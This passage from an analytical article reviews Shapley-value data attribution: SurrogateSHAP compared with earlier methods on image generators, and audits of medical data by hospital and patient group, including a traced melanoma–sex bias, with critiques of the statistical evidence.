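The two Shapley methods used the same number of sampled sets but estimated the Shapley values differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the proxy. Sparsified fine-tuning used ordinary least squares, while the proxy method used trees. When the researchers applied least squares to the proxy's results, its scores were clearly lower than with trees. Fitting trees to the results of sparsified fine-tuning might therefore have narrowed the gap.

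The lead did not hold in every test. When the test sets contained three quarters of the classes, leave-one-out effects predicted FID better, scoring 34.3 against 23.6. This makes sense because larger sets are closer to the full training set, where leave-one-out effects apply. For LPIPS on sets with a quarter of the brands, sparsified fine-tuning scored slightly higher, at 18.6 against 17.4.

### Removing classes, artists and brands

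The removal tests used trained models, so they don't depend on the proxy being accurate. Their results were convincing for the classes. Removing the two classes that *SurrogateSHAP* ranked highest raised FID (lower is better) by 31.7%, compared with about 17.5% for the two ranked highest by leave-one-out effects or by CLIP similarity. Removing the two it ranked lowest raised FID by only 11.9%, compared with 27.9% for the two ranked lowest by leave-one-out effects.

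Removing the top 20% of artists lowered the average aesthetic score by 7.7%, and removing the bottom 20% raised it by 3.6%. These effects are larger than those in the earlier study, but part of the difference may come from the prompts. This definition of the utility leaves out prompts for pictures in the removed artists' styles when scoring the new model. If those pictures had scored above average, leaving them out would lower the average even if the model's other pictures stayed the same.

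Removing the top ten fashion brands lowered diversity by 17.5%, but removing the top 20 lowered it by only 0.6%. These changes varied by about eight percentage points between runs, so the ranking may still be useful, but a single removal is weak evidence for it. Measured by LPIPS, removing the top 20 brands from a summed gradient method did more damage (an 8.7% increase) than removing the top 20 from *SurrogateSHAP* (3.6%).

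Removing the 15 lowest-ranked brands raised diversity by 12.8%. But *SurrogateSHAP* warns that pruning data to improve one quality score could systematically remove minority groups or marginalised artistic styles. The risk is especially high with the utility used for artists, because it depends on one model's predictions of what people find attractive.

### Why the earlier method scored lower in 2026

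Sparsified fine-tuning scored much lower in the second study, although four of its five authors had developed the method. The set-ups differed in several ways:

| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Class model | 35.7 million parameters, no class labels | 10.4 million parameters, with class labels |
| Score for classes, Inception Score | 61.5 | 40.0 |
| Artist model | LoRA, same prompt for every artist | All weights fine-tuned, artist named in the prompt |
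| Artist utility | 90th percentile of 50 images | Average of 150 images |
| Sampled sets of artists | 1,000 | 700 |
| Score for artists | 61.4 or 51.6 | 18.9 |

The drop therefore doesn't show that the original results were wrong. For the same reason, the proxy's 79.7 on the classes isn't an improvement on 61.5, and its 39.0 on the artists isn't a step back from 61.4. (The text of the 2026 paper gives 44.14 for the artists, but its table of results has 39.0.)

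The new task was not simply harder, either. For the Inception Score of the classes, the result for leave-one-out effects rose from 30.7 to 48.3 between the two studies, while the result for sparsified fine-tuning fell. For the artists, the average aesthetic score of an artist's own paintings became a weaker predictor, with its result falling from 24.9 to 6.9.

Labels and names in the prompts are probably an important part of the explanation. A model without labels generates whatever it has learned, so a class disappears from its output only if the model loses the ability to generate it. With labels, the researchers choose which classes appear, so the mix of prompts can account for much of the utility, and the proxy reproduces that mix exactly. The proxy could not have valued the artists in the 2024 study, because every painting had the same prompt, "a Post-Impressionist painting", with no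 artist's name to leave out.

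## Audits of medical data by hospital and patient group

The group value of each hospital's data may also help to diagnose why a cancer predictor performs poorly or why an image generator has picked up a bias. According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), Shapley values of training data are increasingly seen as a standard tool for judging data quality, particularly in healthcare.

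### Nottingham and colon cancer

An early audit used data from UK Biobank, a study that recruited about half a million people at centres across the UK between 2006 and 2010. Ghorbani and Zou treated 22 centres as players. They trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict colon, skin and breast cancer. Half of the patients in each dataset were diagnosed with the cancer within two years of their visit. The colon cancer training set was the smallest, with 3,180 patients.

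Nottingham had a clearly negative Shapley value for colon cancer, meaning that adding its patients to other centres' data lowered the model's accuracy on average. Ghorbani and Zou suggested that the cause was age, the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the full dataset. The age difference between diagnosed and healthy patients was significant across all centres (p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶) but not in Nottingham (p = 0.14), so a model would learn less about age from Nottingham's patients.

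This is plausible, but the two p-values are weak evidence for it, because a p-value depends on the number of patients as well as on the size of the difference. By UK Biobank's own counts, 33,854 of its 502,150 participants joined in Nottingham. The same proportion of the training set would be about 214 patients. Ghorbani and Zou used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the age at which the shares of diagnosed and healthy patients below that age differ most. If both tests used the training patients, half of them diagnosed, the p-values correspond to these differences:

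| Patients | Number | p-value | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All centres | 3,180 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | about 9 percentage points |
| Nottingham | about 214 | 0.14 | about 16 percentage points |

On these assumptions, the age difference in Nottingham was larger than in the whole dataset and failed to reach significance only because the sample was small. The test also doesn't show the direction of the difference. Nottingham's diagnosed patients could have been younger than its healthy ones, which would better explain why its data made the model's predictions worse. But Ghorbani and Zou don't report how many patients each test used, and the comparison could change if the overall test used a smaller sample than assumed.

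Nottingham's value could also be partly due to chance. The audit produced 66 values, one for each combination of centre and cancer, and the most extreme of 66 noisy estimates will often look striking. The colon cancer test set probably had about 400 patients. If the forest was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, the average centre's value would be 0.7 percentage points, or about three more patients classified correctly out of 400.

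The choice of model matters too. Ghorbani and Zou valued the same 22 centres for ten cancers with three kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests, and nearest neighbours, which classifies a patient by the most similar patients in the training set. The rank correlations between the centres' values were moderate at best for colon cancer:

| Models compared | Colon cancer | Average of ten cancers | Range |
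|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.18 to 0.80 |
| Logistic regression and nearest neighbours | 0.33 | 0.32 | −0.17 to 0.53 |
| Random forest and nearest neighbours | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.16 to 0.57 |

Some of this disagreement is probably sampling error, and some of it is real, since different models learn different things from the same patients. So a low value under one model isn't enough to conclude that a centre keeps poor records.

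Nottingham's negative value doesn't show that the finished model would improve without that centre. Ghorbani and Zou stopped adding centres once accuracy was close to that of the full model, so Nottingham's value comes mainly from training sets with fewer centres. They could have tested its removal directly by training one more random forest without Nottingham, but they don't report doing so.

### Patient groups by gender, race and age

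The second audit is in an appendix to *What is your data worth?*, a version of the 2019 conference paper *Data Shapley*. Ghorbani and Zou divided hospital patients into 146 groups by gender, race and age. They trained a model on 60,000 records to predict whether a patient would return to hospital. It was right 58.4% of the time on balanced data, where guessing would be right half the time. The 146 groups therefore shared a gain of only 8.4 percentage points, or about 0.06 points each on average.

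Groups of older patients had higher values than groups of younger ones, and groups from racial minorities had lower values. Groups of women tended to have higher values than groups of men.

Group size alone could produce the same ranking. The records come from *Impact of HbA1c Measurement on Hospital Readmission Rates* (Strack, DeShazo and colleagues, 2014) and cover hospital stays of people with diabetes at 130 US hospitals and health networks. Of the 69,984 patients in the final dataset, 66% were over 60, 75% were white and 53% were women. If every patient contributed the same amount, the groups with the highest values would tend to be older, white and female.

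The groups differ greatly in size. If the 60,000 training records have the same proportions, gender, race and age are independent, and the age bands are ten years wide, as in the published data, each ten-year group of white women over 60 would average about 3,900 patients, and each group of African American men under 30 about 44. Gender affects group size much less than race and age do, since there were only 14% more women than men.

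Size may not be the whole explanation, because older patients' records might also improve the model more per person, for example if they contain more earlier hospital visits. A ranking by total value can't show whether they do. A group of 4,000 patients worth 0.2 percentage points ranks far above a group of 44 worth 0.01, although patients in the small group contribute more than four times as much on average. Someone deciding whom to recruit next needs the value per patient or, preferably, a test of what a fixed number of new patients from each group would add.

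The test set can also favour large groups. Accuracy is an average over test patients, so by linearity a group's value is an average of its values for different kinds of test patient, weighted by their share of the test set. Suppose 75% of test patients are white and 18% are African American. A group that raises accuracy by one point for white patients only gets 0.75 points, and a group that raises it by one point for African American patients only gets 0.18, though each is equally useful to the patients it helps.

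Another of Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, which valued images individually, shows how much the test set can matter. They trained a model to recognise gender on a collection of faces that was 21% female, and tested it on a collection balanced by sex and skin colour. All the images with negative values showed men, and the most valuable fifth showed women, probably because the model had few examples of a group that made up half of the test set.

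The choice of categories also affects the values. Strack and colleagues used three age bands because the relationship between age and readmission changed at about 30 and 60. Those bands would put two thirds of the patients in the oldest one, and its groups would probably have much higher values than narrower groups of the same patients. Regrouping can also change the order of whole age bands, as it did in Lee and colleagues' diabetes experiment. The published data allow up to 180 combinations of gender, race and ten-year age band, counting missing and unknown entries, and Ghorbani and Zou don't explain how they arrived at 146.

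Removing the most valuable groups first caused a large drop in accuracy, which supports using the values to identify groups that matter as a whole. But if the most valuable groups are also the largest, removing them takes away the most data. A fairer comparison would remove the same number of patients at random. Another check would be to shuffle the patients among the 146 groups while keeping each group's size. If the values stayed similar, they would mostly reflect size and not gender, race or age.

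### A link between sex and melanoma in generated images

The third audit, in *SurrogateSHAP*, looks for the source of a bias in an image generator. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 9,922 magnified photographs of skin lesions from ten hospitals. They used at most 1,200 photographs from each hospital and tried to balance them by sex and diagnosis. Each prompt named a hospital.

They also trained two classifiers on real photographs, one to predict the patient's sex and one to predict melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The utility was the rank correlation between the two classifiers' scores on the generated images. Ideally it would be close to zero, but it was 0.21, so images that the first classifier associated with one sex, apparently men, tended to get higher melanoma scores from the second. A high Shapley value here means that a hospital's data adds to this unwanted correlation.

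The researchers estimated the ten values from 100 of the 1,024 possible sets of hospitals, using images from the finished model instead of retraining for each set. Hospital 7 had the highest value and Hospital 9 the lowest. The researchers inspected the photographs only after estimating the values. Many from Hospital 7 showed hair, which is more common in photographs of men and can look like the dark pigment of a melanoma. Many from Hospital 9 showed ruler marks, which usually appear beside benign lesions and had no correlation with sex.

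They then retrained the generator without Hospital 7's data. For comparison, they also retrained it without the data from Hospital 10, which had the strongest correlation between recorded sex and diagnosis (0.17).

| Training data | Correlation in generated images |
|---|---|
| All ten hospitals | 0.21 |
| Without Hospital 7 | 0.0005 |
| Without Hospital 10 | 0.11 |

This is the strongest evidence in the three audits because it measures the effect of removing a whole hospital. The hospital with the most suspicious labels was not the one whose removal helped most, so checking the labels isn't enough. Removing Hospital 10 cut the correlation by nearly half, though *SurrogateSHAP* calls the effect marginal.

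The difference between the two removals is less certain than the table suggests. The p-values for 0.21 and 0.11 imply samples of several hundred images, which give each correlation a sampling error of about 0.04. The two removals therefore differ by only about twice the error of the comparison, even before allowing for randomness in training. (The p-value printed for the correlation of 0.0005 is 0.00039. This must be a mistake, because such a small correlation would need about 50 million images to be that significant.)

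The researchers report only two removals, so removing another hospital might have lowered the correlation just as much. They could have tested all ten hospitals by training ten models.

Removing a hospital may change the test, as removing an artist did. If the researchers prompted the new model only for the nine remaining hospitals, the correlation could have fallen even if the images for those hospitals stayed the same. That result would still be useful to a developer who no longer needs images in Hospital 7's style, but it would not show that Hospital 7 had affected how the model draws other hospitals' lesions.

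### How a correlation can come from differences between hospitals

*SurrogateSHAP* suggests that the contrast between Hospitals 7 and 10 comes from interactions between hospitals, and that only its method captures them. Interactions are possible, but the two removals don't establish them, because hair in Hospital 7's photographs could produce the same result alone.

Hospitals can also interact through this utility when neither hospital's images link sex and melanoma on their own. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of images, and the classifiers' scores are uncorrelated within each hospital. If one hospital's images score on average one standard deviation higher on both classifiers, the correlation across all the images is about 0.2. Removing either hospital brings the correlation to zero, so each has a group value of about 0.1.

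Hospital 7's high value could mean that its hairier images look both more male and more like melanoma than its other images. It could also mean that its images as a whole look different from the other hospitals' images. Measuring the correlation in images generated for Hospital 7 alone would help tell these cases apart and would require no further training.

The classifiers could also account for part of the correlation. Generated images don't show real patients, so the audit depends on predictions of sex and melanoma. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, the sex classifier ranks them correctly about 75% of the time. The equivalent figure for melanoma is 94%. If the sex classifier relies on hair and the melanoma classifier mistakes hair for pigment, images with visible hair will score high on both, even if the generator copies its training data faithfully. Running both classifiers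 on the real photographs would show how much of the correlation was already there.

### Testing whether hair or age is the cause

Hospital 7's group value doesn't show which of its photographs were responsible, or whether the cause was hair, lighting, the camera or the kind of patient the hospital treats. Retraining without the hospital's data doesn't separate these causes either, because it removes them all at once.

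Inspecting the data afterwards can suggest a cause, but almost any hospital will look unusual in some way. Ghorbani and Zou's experiments on individual UK Biobank patients used 285 features. If a centre's patients were a random sample of the whole population, about 14 of those features would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Looking first at age, the most important predictor, was sensible, but it doesn't rule out the other features as causes.

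Testing the hair explanation requires removing some of Hospital 7's photographs and keeping the rest:

| Photographs removed from Hospital 7 | If hair is the cause | If the camera is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Correlation falls | Correlation falls |
| Only those with hair | Correlation falls | Correlation falls partly, if at all |
| The same number without hair | Correlation stays or rises | Correlation falls partly, if at all |

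Only the last two rows distinguish the explanations, and the researchers report only the first. Digitally removing the hair would be a more specific test, because it keeps every patient in the training set. An analyst could also replace Nottingham's patients with the same number from other centres, matched for age and diagnosis. If these substitutes also had a negative value, age would be a much more convincing explanation.

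*SurrogateSHAP* recommends using its values for diagnosis, alongside other safety checks, and not as the only basis for removing data. If hair is the cause, a developer could remove it from every hospital's photographs and keep the rest of what Hospital 7 supplied, but if the camera is the cause, removing the hair would leave the correlation in place.
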